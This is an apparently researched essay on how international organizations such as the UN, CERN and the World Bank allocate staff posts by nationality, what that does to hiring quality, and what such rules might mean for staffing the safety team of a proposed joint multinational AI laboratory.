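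The two bodies' reports don't show which design produces better work. Both reports warn that safeguards are inadequate, but the bodies have the same chair, and three other members of the UN panel had roles in the Safety Report as advisers or as a government's nominee. The UN panel could also draw on the earlier Safety Report. In 2026 the Safety Report also narrowed its scope to risks from the most capable systems, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's broader work.

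Neither body has had to recruit full-time researchers. A computer scientist in Kampala can join the UN panel without moving, taking a pay cut or giving up a permanent job. These obstacles are among the reasons CERN and ITER struggle to recruit from certain countries, and a laboratory run jointly by several states would face all three. Its staff would also have to run experiments on unreleased models, whereas panel members summarize research others have already done. A panel of 40 can cope with a few members who contribute little, because the others can write the report, but a team of eight researchers that hires one person who can't do the work loses an eighth of its capacity until that person leaves.

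## What decides how many posts a country's nationals hold

An organization may employ many Danes because its rules favour them, because many suitable Danes apply, or because the Danish government works hard to place them. Political scientists have tried to separate these causes with staff records, mostly from the UN system. This is difficult mainly because rich countries tend to have all three advantages.

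A strong link between a country's wealth and its number of UN staff could arise without any pressure from powerful governments, because the UN's formula gives more posts to countries that contribute more to the budget, and contributions largely follow national income. If the UN filled its 5,100 geographical posts strictly by this formula, with no lobbying and no regard to who applied, a country that paid 10% of the budget would get about 291 posts and one that paid 1% would get about 39, leaving population aside.

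Powerful governments may have influenced the rule for allocating posts. Parizek, in *International Organisations' Quest for Information*, notes that several organizations allocate posts mainly by economic power. Badache, in *(Lack-Of) Geographical Diversity in International Organizations*, argues that the UN's personnel practices reproduce global hierarchies, even though they are meant to widen representation. An organization can therefore hire disproportionately from rich countries without any manager breaking a rule or doing a government a favour.

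### Education and experience

Organizations in the UN system are supposed to hire on merit, which they judge by education and experience. If they do, nationals of countries with many educated and experienced people should hold more posts. A comparison of staff records from 34 organizations with the supply of candidates in 174 member states found that countries with more people who have relevant work and regional experience have significantly higher representation, but a larger supply of educated people makes no difference.

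The result for education is less surprising given that professional posts often require a degree. Most serious applicants probably have one, so a recruiter can't use it to choose between them. Experience still varies a great deal among people who meet the minimum requirements.

The result for experience supports the view that merit matters, but governments can also create experience. *Behind closed doors* (2024), which draws on interviews with UN officials, describes three ways in which states influence hiring informally: financial contributions, social networks, and educational and institutional routes that groom candidates. A government that pays for a young economist to spend two years at a UN agency gives that person the experience the agency will look for later. In the statistics, the economist counts as supply, although the government paid for the experience.

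National totals also don't show who applied. CERN's applicant data show that Germans are already underrepresented among applicants, but few organizations publish similar data.

### Headquarters, embassies and senior posts

In *A Representative Bureaucracy Perspective on Workforce Composition in International Organizations*, Badache (2020) used UN Secretariat personnel statistics broken down by staff category. The study found that a country's representation depended mainly on the location of headquarters, diplomacy and political representation, meaning the country's place on the intergovernmental side of the UN. The strength of these influences varied by staff category. Location probably matters most for clerical staff, whom the UN usually hires locally.

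The effect of diplomacy should be easiest to see in senior posts. The ranges apply to these posts in principle, but in practice the UN has looked almost entirely at the total number of staff from each country. A country's share of senior posts therefore reflects its influence, or its supply of suitable people, more than the formula.

The UN's yearbooks list about 80 senior Secretariat officials for each year from 1947 to 2007. Relative to population, the most overrepresented countries were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Sweden has had about 0.8% of the world economy since 1950 but held 4.3% of the senior posts. Under today's formula, a country that paid 0.8% of the budget would be due about 0.65% of posts, so the formula can't explain Sweden's share. China averaged about 1% of the senior posts, although it has had a permanent seat on the Security Council throughout.

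Differences in assessed contributions account for about 70% of the variation in countries' shares of these posts, while differences in population account for 11%. But contributions follow national income so closely that the data can't show whether paying for the UN or having a large economy matters more. Countries with larger numbers of people with higher education tend to hold more senior posts, but they also tend to have larger economies and armies, so the data can't isolate the effect of education either.

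The link with honest government is weaker. Countries with less corruption held more senior posts, as the Charter's demand for integrity might suggest, but the link disappeared after adjusting for wealth, diplomacy and other sources of power. The corruption figures begin only in the 1990s, so the comparison for earlier decades is based on the assumption that countries' levels of corruption had not changed before then.

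The number of embassies a country runs is the most reliable predictor of how many posts its nationals hold. When a country's share of the world's embassies rises by one percentage point, its share of senior UN posts rises by 0.6 to 0.7 points, or about half a post out of 80. This holds when each country is compared with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries don't fully explain it.

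Even so, the number of embassies a country has may not measure its lobbying, because a large diplomatic service also trains people for senior UN jobs. In 2007 the new Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, chose Lynn Pascoe, the US ambassador to Indonesia, to run the UN's political department. Other countries objected that Pascoe was too close to the State Department. Pascoe's diplomatic career was both a qualification for the job and the reason other governments were suspicious, and a count of embassies can't separate a country's supply of qualified candidates from its lobbying.

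### The leader's own country

The timing of appointments is a better test of influence. A country's wealth and schools change slowly, but one of its nationals may suddenly become head of a UN agency. If the number of its nationals on the agency's staff then starts to grow faster, wealth and schools are unlikely to be the reason.

When a country's national was head or deputy head of a UN agency, the number of the country's professional staff there grew by about four percentage points more over the following year, according to data on 25 agencies from 1996 to 2022. The comparison follows each country's staff at each agency over time and removes changes that affected everyone in a given year. A country with 100 professionals at an agency would gain about four extra a year, or 20 over a five-year term if the effect stayed constant. Some estimates suggest the effect weakens over time.

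For most countries the gain is small in absolute terms. For a country with ten professionals at an agency, 4% is less than half a person a year. The effect did not extend to clerical and support staff, whom agencies hire mostly from the local labour market.

Leaders' home countries weren't gaining staff unusually fast before the appointment, which makes it less likely that the agency chose its leader from a country whose influence was already growing. But a government that wins a leadership post has often campaigned for it, and may have promised money. Governments made larger voluntary contributions when one of their nationals was in charge, and larger contributions were associated with more staff from that country. Donors can sometimes supply people for the programmes they fund, so a country's staff numbers could rise without the leader favouring anyone. More of the leader's compatriots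 may also apply once they see one of their own in charge.

Cooperation between the agency and the leader's country also increased, judging by a database of news reports. This partly overlaps with the effect of money, because the database counts a donation to a joint project as cooperation.

The effect was stronger in agencies that depend on voluntary contributions, as expected if money is part of the explanation, but the difference could be due to chance. The advantage faded for rich countries after 2010 and became clearer for developing countries.

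A country's staff numbers also rose when the leader came from a state that voted similarly in the General Assembly or belonged to the same regional organization, such as the African Union. A shared language can't fully explain this, because the link remained among friendly states with different languages. Governments may trade favours, or leaders may know more good candidates from countries they deal with often.

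### Whether staffs have become more representative

In *The Increasing Representativeness of International Organizations' Secretariats*, Parizek and Stephen used staff figures from 35 UN bodies between 1997 and 2015 to test whether the mix of nationalities changed only as power changed, as it would if powerful states controlled hiring completely. The staffs came to resemble the world's population more closely, mainly because powerful states became less overrepresented. This shift was strongest in large, prominent organizations. The need for an effective staff influenced the mix to about the same degree throughout.

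The desirable ranges are unlikely to have caused this. They give population a weight of only 5%, so an organization that followed the UN's formula more strictly would shift posts towards nationals of its main contributors. Parizek and Stephen attribute the change to growing pressure on organizations to look representative, which fits the stronger effect in prominent ones. Large organizations may also have expanded their work in poorer countries and hired more people who knew those countries.

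Most of the gains went to countries other than the big emerging powers. Parizek and Stephen's *The long march through the institutions* follows Brazil, Russia, India and China over two decades and finds that some posts moved from established to emerging powers. The shift was modest. According to Parizek and Stephen's *Emerging powers want more staff in international organisations*, these four countries' share of staff at the International Monetary Fund rose from 10% to 14% between 2004 and 2015, while the share of the G7, a group of established economic powers, fell from 47% to 43%. The number of Americans dropped from 477 to 366, and the number of Chinese rose from 43 to 99.

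At the World Trade Organization, the emerging powers' share rose from about 7% to 10% between 2000 and 2015. However, the later figure includes Russia and the earlier one doesn't, so the rise among the other three must have been smaller. At the UN, nearly all the G7 countries and emerging powers lost share between 1997 and 2015, so other countries gained it. India was an exception: its share of professional staff rose from 2.1% to 2.7%.

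The distribution of senior posts in the UN Secretariat changed much less. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand held 41% of these posts in 1965 and 45% in 2005, although their share of the world's population fell from 18% to 13%. Americans held over 30% of senior posts in the UN's early years. They later lost many of them, but on average the posts went to countries that had been American allies in 1950.

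### Telling a rule from influence

China and India provide a rough test of whether the formula decides who gets posts. China's share of the UN's professional staff stayed at about 1.8% from 1997 to 2015. Around 2020, China was paying 12% of the regular budget and India about 0.8%. At those contribution levels, the formula would give China about 7.7% of posts and India about 1.5%. Yet in 2015 the professional staff included about 50% more Indians than Chinese.

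The test is imperfect because the budget figures are later than the staff figures and the ranges don't cover many professional posts. But China was still far below its range in a late 2024 count that included only the posts covered. Chinese nationals made up about 4% of the staff counted, while the midpoint of China's range was 9.5% of posts.

Power doesn't explain China's position either, unless its government made little effort to use it. A shortage of suitable Chinese applicants seems more likely, but confirming that would take figures on applications by nationality.

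Another way to test the formula's effect is to compare the posts it covers with those it doesn't. Rich countries can lobby for either kind, but the formula's ranges should help them only with the posts it covers. If Americans were equally common in both, the formula would probably not be the reason they are hired.

Such a comparison became possible in January 2024, when the UN added posts in political missions and peace operations to the count. The UN's shortfall figures imply that Americans were about 12% of the staff counted at the end of 2023, but only about 8% of the roughly 740 people added by autumn 2024. The Chinese share was about 4% in the first group and between 2% and 3% in the second. The lower shares in the second group are what one would expect if the ranges had been helping countries that were short of staff.

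Location could also produce this result, because many of the older posts are in New York, where Americans have an advantage, while most of the added posts are in the field. Japan fits the theory less well. Relative to its size, it was much further below its range than the United States, but its share was at least as high among the added staff as among those already counted, at 2% to 3%.

A stronger test would compare later hiring for the added posts, which now come under the ranges, with hiring for similar posts funded by voluntary contributions, which still don't. If the ranges influence hiring, the first group should gain more Japanese and Chinese recruits than the second. Comparing the groups over the same years would remove the effect of anything that affected both, such as a new Secretary-General or a rise in Chinese applications.

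There was almost no hiring to study in the first year. The UN counted 3,901 staff at the end of January 2024 and 3,898 at the end of November. About 500 of the 1,289 added posts seem to have been vacant when they joined the system, and filling them would have given the ranges many chances to influence hiring. Later job cuts will make the comparison harder, because a nationality's share can now rise just because people of other nationalities leave.

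Comparing agencies with different formulas would avoid some of these problems. Japan, for example, has the same government, wealth and universities whichever agency is hiring. In 1996 the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) gave contributions far more weight than UNESCO did. If formulas matter, Japan should hold a larger share of posts at WIPO than at UNESCO, after allowing for the different specialists each agency needs.

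### What rules have moved

The UN's own hiring figures give the best estimate of the desirable ranges' effect. Between 2020 and 2024, applicants from underrepresented countries had an advantage that gained them about 88 posts. Even if the ranges caused all of that advantage, their effect was less than a seventh of the shortfall that remained.

There is no sign that hiring has raised the number of countries within range. That number fell from 108 in 2019 to 103 in 2023, then rose to 122 in 2024, mostly because the United Nations changed what it counted. Recruiting more people does not seem to be enough by itself. In 2022 the UN hired about a quarter more people from outside than in 2021, yet the number within range fell from 106 to 105.

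Managers have also missed their target of hiring half their recruits from underrepresented countries. Firmer measures have changed the mix of nationalities more. At ITER, the share of new staff from outside the EU rose sharply after a new Director-General made recruiting them a priority, although better benefits and more applications probably helped.

By 2017, the European Commission's reserved posts had helped end the shortage of staff from newer member states in the entry grades, but not in the higher grades. Officials take years to rise through the grades. For the most senior jobs, governments with large diplomatic services also have more experienced candidates to offer and more people to lobby for them.

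## What nationality rules do to the quality of hires and of work

Reserving posts changes a staff's mix of nationalities faster than outreach or targets do, but it also splits one competition into two smaller ones. How much the quality of hires falls depends mostly on how many good applicants each group has.

### Choosing from separate pools

Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten similar posts. Their ability follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and the employer can rank them perfectly, so it hires the best 1%. In a large pool, the average ability of the people it hires is:

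average hire = φ(z) ÷ p

The average hire is φ(z)/p standard deviations above the average applicant in ability. Here p is the share of applicants hired, z is the ability level that this share exceeds, measured in standard deviations from the average applicant, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. If the best 1% are hired, z is 2.33 and φ(z) is 0.0267, so the average hire is 0.0267 ÷ 0.01 = 2.67 standard deviations above the average applicant.

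Now suppose the employer must reserve five of the ten posts for a country that has 100 of the applicants. It hires the best 5% of those 100, who average 2.06. The other five posts go to the best 0.56% of the remaining 900, who average 2.86. All ten hires together average 2.46, which is 0.21 lower than before.

The country would have won about one post in an open competition, so the rule gives it about four extra, filled by people who replace stronger candidates from elsewhere. The overall average falls by only 0.2 of a standard deviation, but the five people in reserved posts average 0.8 of a standard deviation below the other five, a difference colleagues might well notice.

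Outreach can reverse the loss. If the country's pool grows from 100 to 400 with no change in average ability, the employer takes the best 1.25% of them, who average 2.59. With the other five at 2.86, the overall average is 2.72, slightly higher than in the original open competition. This gain comes entirely from the extra applicants. An open competition among all 1,300 people would have averaged 2.75, and the country would have won about three posts without any reserved posts.

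| | Five reserved posts | Other five posts | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition, 1,000 applicants | – | – | 2.67 |
| Five posts reserved, country has 100 applicants | 2.06 | 2.86 | 2.46 |
| Five posts reserved, country has 400 applicants | 2.59 | 2.86 | 2.72 |
| Open competition, 1,300 applicants | – | – | 2.75 |

The formula is exact only for very large pools. For pools of this size, the true averages for all ten hires are 0.02 to 0.04 lower, which doesn't affect the comparison.

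The example also assumes that applicants are equally good, on average, wherever they come from. If the country's 100 applicants were half a standard deviation better than the rest, reserving five posts would lower the quality of hires by only about 0.05. If they were half a standard deviation worse, it would lower it by about 0.42. Applicants from underrepresented countries may often be better than the rest. The few who applied to CERN did unusually well, although managers may have favoured them.

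### Imperfect selection and small pools

Interviews and CVs are only partly accurate, so some of the applicants with the highest scores were lucky. If the correlation between scores and ability is 0.5, a candidate who scores two standard deviations above average is, on average, only one above in ability. At that correlation, all the figures in the table halve, to 1.33 for open competition, 1.23 for reserved posts, and 1.36 for reserved posts with outreach.

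Poor selection therefore shrinks both the loss from reserving posts and the gain from outreach. If scores were unrelated to ability, a nationality quota would not lower the quality of hires, because the employer would already be choosing at random. A quota lowers quality most at organizations that are very good at judging candidates.

The number of applicants matters even more for a single senior post. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 200 of them come from the favoured country. The best of the 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of the 200 is 2.75 above it, so reserving the post for that country lowers the expected quality of the hire by about 0.5 standard deviations. If only ten people in the world are qualified and two of them come from that country, the averages are 1.54 and 0.56, so the loss is about twice as large even though the country still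 has a fifth of the candidates.

Ceilings instead exclude people from countries that already have many staff. If 600 of the 1,000 applicants for the ten posts come from a country that has reached its ceiling, the employer must choose from the other 400. The average quality of the hires falls from 2.67 to 2.34, a larger loss than in the example of reserved posts. A ceiling on a country with 5% of the applicants would make almost no difference.

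Milder rules do less harm to quality. A tie-breaker applies only when a panel judges two candidates equal, so it can lower quality only if the panel missed a difference between them. A limit on interviews, such as CERN's, does harm only when it excludes someone who would have been hired.

### Evidence from hiring

No published study seems to have compared the quality of an international organization's hires before and after it adopted a geographic balance rule. Such a study would be hard to do because organizations rarely publish staff appraisals by nationality, and nobody records how well the rejected candidates would have done. Organizations also tend to introduce new rules alongside other changes, such as the better benefits that ITER introduced while it was recruiting outside Europe.

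The European Commission, the closest comparison, has held some recruitment competitions only for nationals of new member states. *Representative Bureaucracy and Specialist Knowledge in the European Commission* (Christensen, Van den Bekerom and Van der Voet, 2017) examined the official notices of 187 competitions for administrators between 1958 and 2015. About 72 of these admitted only certain nationalities. In competitions decided entirely by tests, specialist knowledge made up 22% of the tests in the restricted competitions and 31% in the open ones. The restricted competitions were also less likely to give credit for degrees beyond the minimum requirement.

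The difference over degrees arose almost entirely because restricted competitions were more often for junior posts or in generalist fields than open ones. But allowing for the grade and field of the posts slightly widened the gap in the tests' specialist content, to about 11 percentage points. Christensen and colleagues suggest that the Commission wanted recruits from new member states who would adapt easily to its culture, and that it saw young generalists as more adaptable than specialists. This is plausible, but they have no direct evidence of what the Commission's recruiters were thinking.

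The notices show only what the Commission asked for. The people it hired may have been just as good, since the new member states gave it many more candidates to choose from and its jobs were especially attractive there. Other research on the EU's eastward enlargement suggests these recruits were generally well educated.

Even so, the study points to a risk that the calculation for separate pools omits. An employer that has to hire certain nationalities may redefine a job so that more candidates from those countries qualify. For example, an inspectorate that couldn't find enough centrifuge engineers from the right countries might ask for general scientists instead. It could then fill every post with excellent people and still be unable to inspect a centrifuge plant.

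Recruiters' accounts are more negative. Henrik Rydén, a co-founder of the careers company Impactpool, writes in *Quotas at the UN and in Multilateral organisations* that he has seen many cases where quotas lowered the quality of the person chosen. He says this happens mostly with senior leaders and senior experts. For junior posts, he thinks organizations get so many applications from around the world that a quota makes little difference.

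The arithmetic predicts that pattern, but Rydén's testimony deserves only modest weight. He gives no figures or examples, and his company sells advice to people who worry about such rules. He also says the UN Secretariat applies its quota strictly, when in fact it regularly hires people from overrepresented countries.

Nationality rules can also do harm by leaving posts empty while the employer looks for more candidates. If a second advertisement takes three months and the person hired stays for five years, the organization loses about 5% of the post's work, so the delay is worthwhile only if the new hire is at least that much better. The CERN department that planned for conscious hiring was worried about delay. The UN's rules seem to cause little delay, and its recent vacancies came mostly from a shortage of cash.

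### What UN staff think diversity does

People who work in mixed teams mostly think the mixture helps. In Badache's thesis, *Geographic Diversity within the United Nations Secretariat* (2021), UN insiders said that geographic diversity makes the organization more effective. According to Badache's *Diversity Effects in International Public Administrations*, their two main reasons were that colleagues from different countries correct each other's biases and bring more of the relevant information to a task.

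In Badache's interviews, one government representative said that a staff full of Scandinavians "will never understand the needs of Ethiopia". A diplomat argued that countries that take in many refugees have a feeling for the problem that others get only from newspapers. A staff member in a team of seven thought that people with different national backgrounds were more likely to find a solution that worked.

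There are good reasons to discount these opinions about performance. Badache says the view is favourable partly because international civil servants already believe in diversity. The staff interviewed also came from two peacebuilding offices in New York, where knowing a country's politics is a large part of the job. A colleague's knowledge of Ethiopia would probably be less useful to an engineer who designs magnets.

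The thesis also found that UN staff are less diverse than their nationalities suggest, because they tend to share values, professional experience and education. Badache thinks this helps mixed teams work well and prevents most friction. But it must also limit how much new information each nationality brings. If a Kenyan and a Dane both studied in London and then spent ten years at the UN, they may differ less from each other than either does from people at home.

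Badache concludes that geographic diversity is very important to the UN for another reason, which is that it satisfies member states. Some staff told Badache that they try to show diplomats a mixed team, because many governments suspect the UN's political department of serving one country or region. Governments are more likely to cooperate with officials they consider impartial, so a mixed staff can help an organization do its job even if nobody's work gets better.

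### Mixed staffs and performance scores

One comparison of 14 UN agencies relates the concentration of staff nationalities to performance scores based on assessments by five donor governments and a joint network of donors. Agencies whose professional staff came from fewer countries tended to have lower scores.

The measure of concentration is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each nationality's share of the staff. Ten nationalities with 10% each give an index of 10 × 0.1² = 0.10. If one nationality has 55% and nine others have 5% each, the index is 0.55² + 9 × 0.05² = 0.325. The comparison allowed for each agency's income, spending, age and freedom to make policy, and for how much its member states disagree.

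This is weak evidence for geographic balance rules. With only 14 agencies, a single unusual one, such as UNRWA, which serves Palestinian refugees, could sway the result. A well-run agency may also attract good applicants from more countries, in which case performance would be causing diversity. The scores reflect what five rich countries (Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States) and the donor network look for in an agency, and the governments of poorer countries might score the same agencies differently. An agency can also have a varied staff without any rule, because it works in many places.

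Clark, Dolan and Hanson (2025), in *Individuals in Institutions*, cite similar findings from UN peacekeeping, where more diverse missions are linked to fewer civilian casualties. But peacekeeping is a poor guide to hiring, because the UN doesn't choose individual soldiers. Governments send whole units, so a mixed mission is mostly a mixture of national contingents. A mission that many governments want to join may also have more political support and better equipment, which could protect civilians whatever the nationalities of its troops.

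Nationality may not be the most useful kind of diversity. *Bureaucratic identity in international organizations*, Davies's thesis on the civilian staff of UN peace operations, finds conflicting demands about what these staff should represent and questions the idea that nationality matters most. For example, a mission in South Sudan might learn more from someone who has lived through a civil war than from someone whose nationality is underrepresented on the staff.

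### How much individuals matter at the World Bank

The World Bank has better data on individual performance than most international organizations, because each of its projects has a named manager and a final rating. Limodio (2020), in *Bureaucrat Allocation in the Public Sector*, matched 715 managers with 3,385 projects in 127 countries between 1980 and 2012. The ratings ran from 1 (highly unsatisfactory) to 6 (highly satisfactory) and averaged 4.2. Limodio estimated each manager's effect on project ratings, controlling for country, sector and year.

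Managers' contributions differed a great deal, with a standard deviation of 0.66 points on the six-point scale. Part of this spread is luck, because many managers had only three or four projects. Among those with more than eight projects, for whom luck matters less, the standard deviation was 0.44.

Limodio's data on managers cover their gender, degrees, languages and experience but not their nationality, so they can't show whether managers of any nationality perform better. They do allow a rough estimate of how a geographic balance rule could affect ratings. If the rule lowered the average manager's performance by 0.2 of a standard deviation, ratings would fall by about 0.09 points. That is a small loss on one project, but the Bank runs thousands. The loss could be somewhat larger, because applicants for these jobs probably vary more than the people hired.

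Clark and colleagues directly examined nationality among 3,643 World Bank project leaders and 431 resident representatives of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They argue that governments can't easily observe how good an official is, so governments judge officials by nationality, university and past employers. They therefore expect an organization that needs a government's cooperation to send someone who looks impressive on those criteria.

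At the IMF, nationals of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan were more likely to go to richer countries and less likely to go to poorer ones. Nationality showed no such pattern at the World Bank. In both organizations, people with advanced economics degrees from elite universities were more likely to go to richer countries. At the Bank, where Clark and colleagues could also measure performance, these marks of prestige, including nationality of a powerful country, were only weakly associated with better performance.

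The two studies measure quality differently and seem to disagree about where the best managers go. Clark and colleagues find that managers who have completed more projects tend to go to richer countries. Limodio finds that better managers tend to work in countries where projects usually do badly, but adjusts for how difficult each country is, so a manager who gets average results in a very difficult place counts as good. Some of Limodio's pattern may also come from the method, because an error that makes a manager look better than they are will make that manager's countries look worse.

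Prejudice can also affect how well an official performs. Célestin Monga, a Cameroonian economist who worked at the World Bank, wrote that at least one European government had refused to work with him because he was African. A manager at the Bank told Clark and colleagues that it had taken years to overcome objections to sending an African project leader to a particular African country. Clark and colleagues interviewed only six officials, but such cases complicate any comparison of results by nationality, because an official may get poor results when a government won't cooperate with them.

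### Loyalty to the home country

Governments often want their nationals on the staff because they hope these staff will be sympathetic. The best test of whether they are comes from contracts on World Bank projects. The borrowing government awards these contracts, but a Bank project leader has to make sure it follows the Bank's rules. In *Divided loyalties?*, Heinzel (2022) studied more than 50,000 contracts on 1,729 projects between 2000 and 2017. In 29% of cases, the project leader was working in their home country.

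In Heinzel's study, when project leaders worked in their own country, its companies were 19 to 21 percentage points more likely to win contracts. Differences between individuals can't explain this result, because the study compares the same leaders at home and abroad. But the estimate mixes the effect of nationality with differences between countries. A large country such as India may supply many project leaders and also have many companies that can win contracts. The more credible estimate is 6 percentage points, which Heinzel found after allowing for the country and year of each contract.

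Favouritism could explain this, but so could local project leaders' knowledge of which local companies are reliable. To separate the two explanations, Heinzel looked at how governments awarded the contracts. A leader who wanted to help a compatriot could let the government restrict the competition, for instance by approaching only one supplier. Restricted procedures were 7 to 8 percentage points less common when leaders worked in their home country, though the strictest comparison showed no clear difference. Local companies' advantage was also no larger under restricted procedures than under open ones.

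Heinzel concludes that the staff were using their local knowledge in the Bank's interest, since the Bank wants to support local companies. The evidence makes crude favouritism unlikely, but it can't rule out subtler kinds, such as overlooking a high price or letting a ministry write a specification that only one local company can meet. A better test would compare the cost of the contracts and the quality of the finished roads and clinics.

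The World Bank's project leaders also had little reason to choose between their country and their employer, because both wanted local companies to do well. An inspector or a safety official is in a harder position when their government wants one answer and the evidence suggests another. Heinzel cites a survey in which UN staff rated foreign colleagues as more impartial towards national actors than colleagues who worked in their own country.

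People can also favour their country's position without being disloyal. The policy views of European Commission officials correlate with public opinion in their home countries. If Poles and Swedes grow up with different opinions about nuclear power, their officials will probably bring some of that difference to Brussels, however strictly they refuse instructions from their governments. A mixed staff limits the influence of any one country's views, but it doesn't make individual officials neutral.

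Whether national experts on loan to the Commission saw their role as that of an expert depended mainly on where they worked and only secondarily on their background. This suggests that an organization can influence loyalty through how it organizes work, for example by having people from several countries check the same result.

### Quotas in India and Sweden

Quotas for castes and for women are older than most nationality rules, and economists and political scientists have studied their effects on performance. India reserves about half the places in its elite civil service: 15% for Scheduled Castes, 7.5% for Scheduled Tribes and 27% for other disadvantaged groups. Candidates for reserved places can get in with lower examination marks.

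Bhavnani and Lee, in *Does Affirmative Action Worsen Bureaucratic Performance?* (2021), tested whether the officers who had entered through reserved places did worse at their jobs. They compared how well districts under these and other officers ran a huge programme that guarantees paid work to rural households, and found that the officers from reserved places performed no worse. No study of an international organization comes as close to testing whether people hired through a quota can do the work.

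Deshpande and Weisskopf, in *Does Affirmative Action Reduce Productivity?* (2014), compared the output of Indian Railways' regional zones between 1980 and 2002, after allowing for the labour, equipment and fuel each zone used. Zones with more employees from Scheduled Castes and Tribes were no less productive. In some estimates, a larger share of these groups in the senior grades was associated with higher productivity. But a railway's output depends on so many other things that a small loss could easily go undetected.

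In 1993 Sweden's Social Democratic Party required its local branches to alternate men and women on their candidate lists. Besley, Folke and colleagues, in *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man* (2017), measured politicians' competence by comparing their earnings in their ordinary jobs with those of similar people. Where the quota raised the share of women by ten percentage points more than elsewhere, the share of competent men rose by about three points.

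Their proposed explanation is that mediocre leaders prefer mediocre followers, who are less likely to replace them. The quota forced parties to drop some men, and weak leaders were often among those who lost their places. Similarly, if a department in an international organization has been hiring people its directors know, such as their former students, a rule that makes it look further afield could improve the staff.

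### Where the pool is small

These results carry over poorly to a small specialist field. Hundreds of thousands of people take the first stage of India's civil service examination for roughly a thousand places a year. Even a group with a small share of the candidates includes thousands of able people, so the last person to get a reserved place is still very good. Sweden's quota reserved places for a group that makes up half the population. But very few states have anyone who has mass-produced biological weapons, as UNMOVIC found when it tried to recruit inspectors from a wide range of countries.

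India also trains its new civil servants for about two years, which gives those who started with lower marks time to catch up. India's quotas partly correct for poor schooling, so examination marks may underestimate the candidates who benefit. That argument doesn't apply to a German engineer or a Japanese statistician, because both countries have excellent universities. Their nationals are scarce at CERN and the UN partly because they can find good jobs at home. Outreach, higher pay or a job for a spouse could attract more of them, but there is no reason to think ordinary selection undervalues those who already apply.

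Team size also matters. Some weak appointments will hardly change the productivity figures of a railway with more than a million employees. But if a team of six has only one expert on a particular kind of failure, a weak appointment to that post may mean that nobody notices the failure. A small team's performance depends less on the average quality of its hires than on whether it has every essential skill.

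If a rule counts nationalities across a whole organization, the employer can choose which posts to use to meet it. When a team needs the world's best specialist in one subject and that person is an American, the employer can hire the American and look for underrepresented nationalities in posts with hundreds of good applicants. The employer loses that choice if the rule applies separately to each small team.

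## What these rules would mean for a joint AI laboratory's safety teams

Several states would fund a joint AI laboratory to develop the most capable AI models. Its safety team would test the models for danger, study how to make them behave as intended, and advise on whether to train or release them. Governments would have the usual reasons to want their own nationals on the team, and an unusual one, because its members would be the first to know how dangerous a new model is. But proposals for such laboratories have devoted far more space to votes and money than to staffing.

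### Hiring in the main proposals

The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It calls for a European laboratory with wide freedom over hiring and pay, and recommends making it a Joint Undertaking, a kind of EU public-private partnership that can choose its own employment conditions. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking for European supercomputers, chose to restrict hiring by nationality, and *Building CERN for AI* says the new laboratory "cannot afford to do the same".

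EuroHPC had trouble recruiting. It added only 21 people in 2023, which brought its staff to 36. EU auditors, whom Petropoulos and colleagues quote, report that EuroHPC blamed its small administrative staff and the scarcity of the specialists it needed, not its nationality requirements. Those requirements can't have made recruiting easier, but the case doesn't show how much harder they made it.

The plan would probably not keep governments out of hiring for long. The members' political representatives would sit on the laboratory's board, with votes weighted partly by each country's investment. They would appoint the Executive Director but have no say in daily decisions. CERN's members don't choose its staff either, yet several tied their support for the next collider to getting more jobs.

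The think tank's plan would spread the less sensitive programmes across institutes in many countries and keep the sensitive work with teams at a central site. Several members would therefore receive money and research without any rule on who gets the central jobs. The laboratory's first members would also be a fairly friendly group of EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would face much more suspicion if the United States and China were members.

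Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, want both of those countries to take part. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. MAGIC would be the only place where anyone could develop advanced AI. Hausenloy and colleagues would like a multinational team of experts, but they think security may rule out recruiting from everywhere. Many countries would join the ban on other development, and fewer would take part in the most advanced research. *Taking control* (2023) also argues for MAGIC and describes it as hiring talented researchers from around the world. Neither work seems to include a formula for dividing the posts among countries.

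MAGIC's scientists would also sign non-compete clauses barring them from similar work after they left, so they could bring very little knowledge home. Governments expect that knowledge to be one of the main benefits of having nationals on the staff. India, for example, limits how long its people stay at ITER because it wants them to bring home what they learn.

Forethought, a research group, prefers Intelsat as a starting point, which countries formed in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat gave members contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their companies' price and quality were competitive. A similar rule for staff would act as a tie-breaker. Japan's payments would help a Japanese candidate only if that candidate was as good as the others.

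The United States began with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes but needed another 12.5% for important decisions, which gave its allies some influence. Even if a joint AI laboratory copied those voting rules, one country could still control it through the staff. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* gives such a project two main aims, one of which is to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. If nearly everyone who understood the models came from that country, the other members' votes would be a weak safeguard, because those members would rely on its nationals to explain what they were voting on.

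On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory, together with the European Commission. According to *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), from the French president's office, the first phase is worth more than €1 billion, and private partners, including the chip company AMD, have promised €800 million over five years. The countries plan to contribute 100 million hours of computing time a year on GPUs, the chips that train AI models. That equals about 11,400 chips running without a break. EFAI should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

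EFAI's staffing rules don't seem to be public yet. Its founders want to "anchor" AI talent in Europe, which suggests that they care more about keeping researchers on the continent than about which member they come from. If they wanted to share out jobs by contribution, they would first have to agree on a price for computing time. At an assumed €2 an hour, the countries' chips would be worth €1 billion over five years, more than the private partners' pledge, but at €1 an hour they would be worth much less than the pledge.

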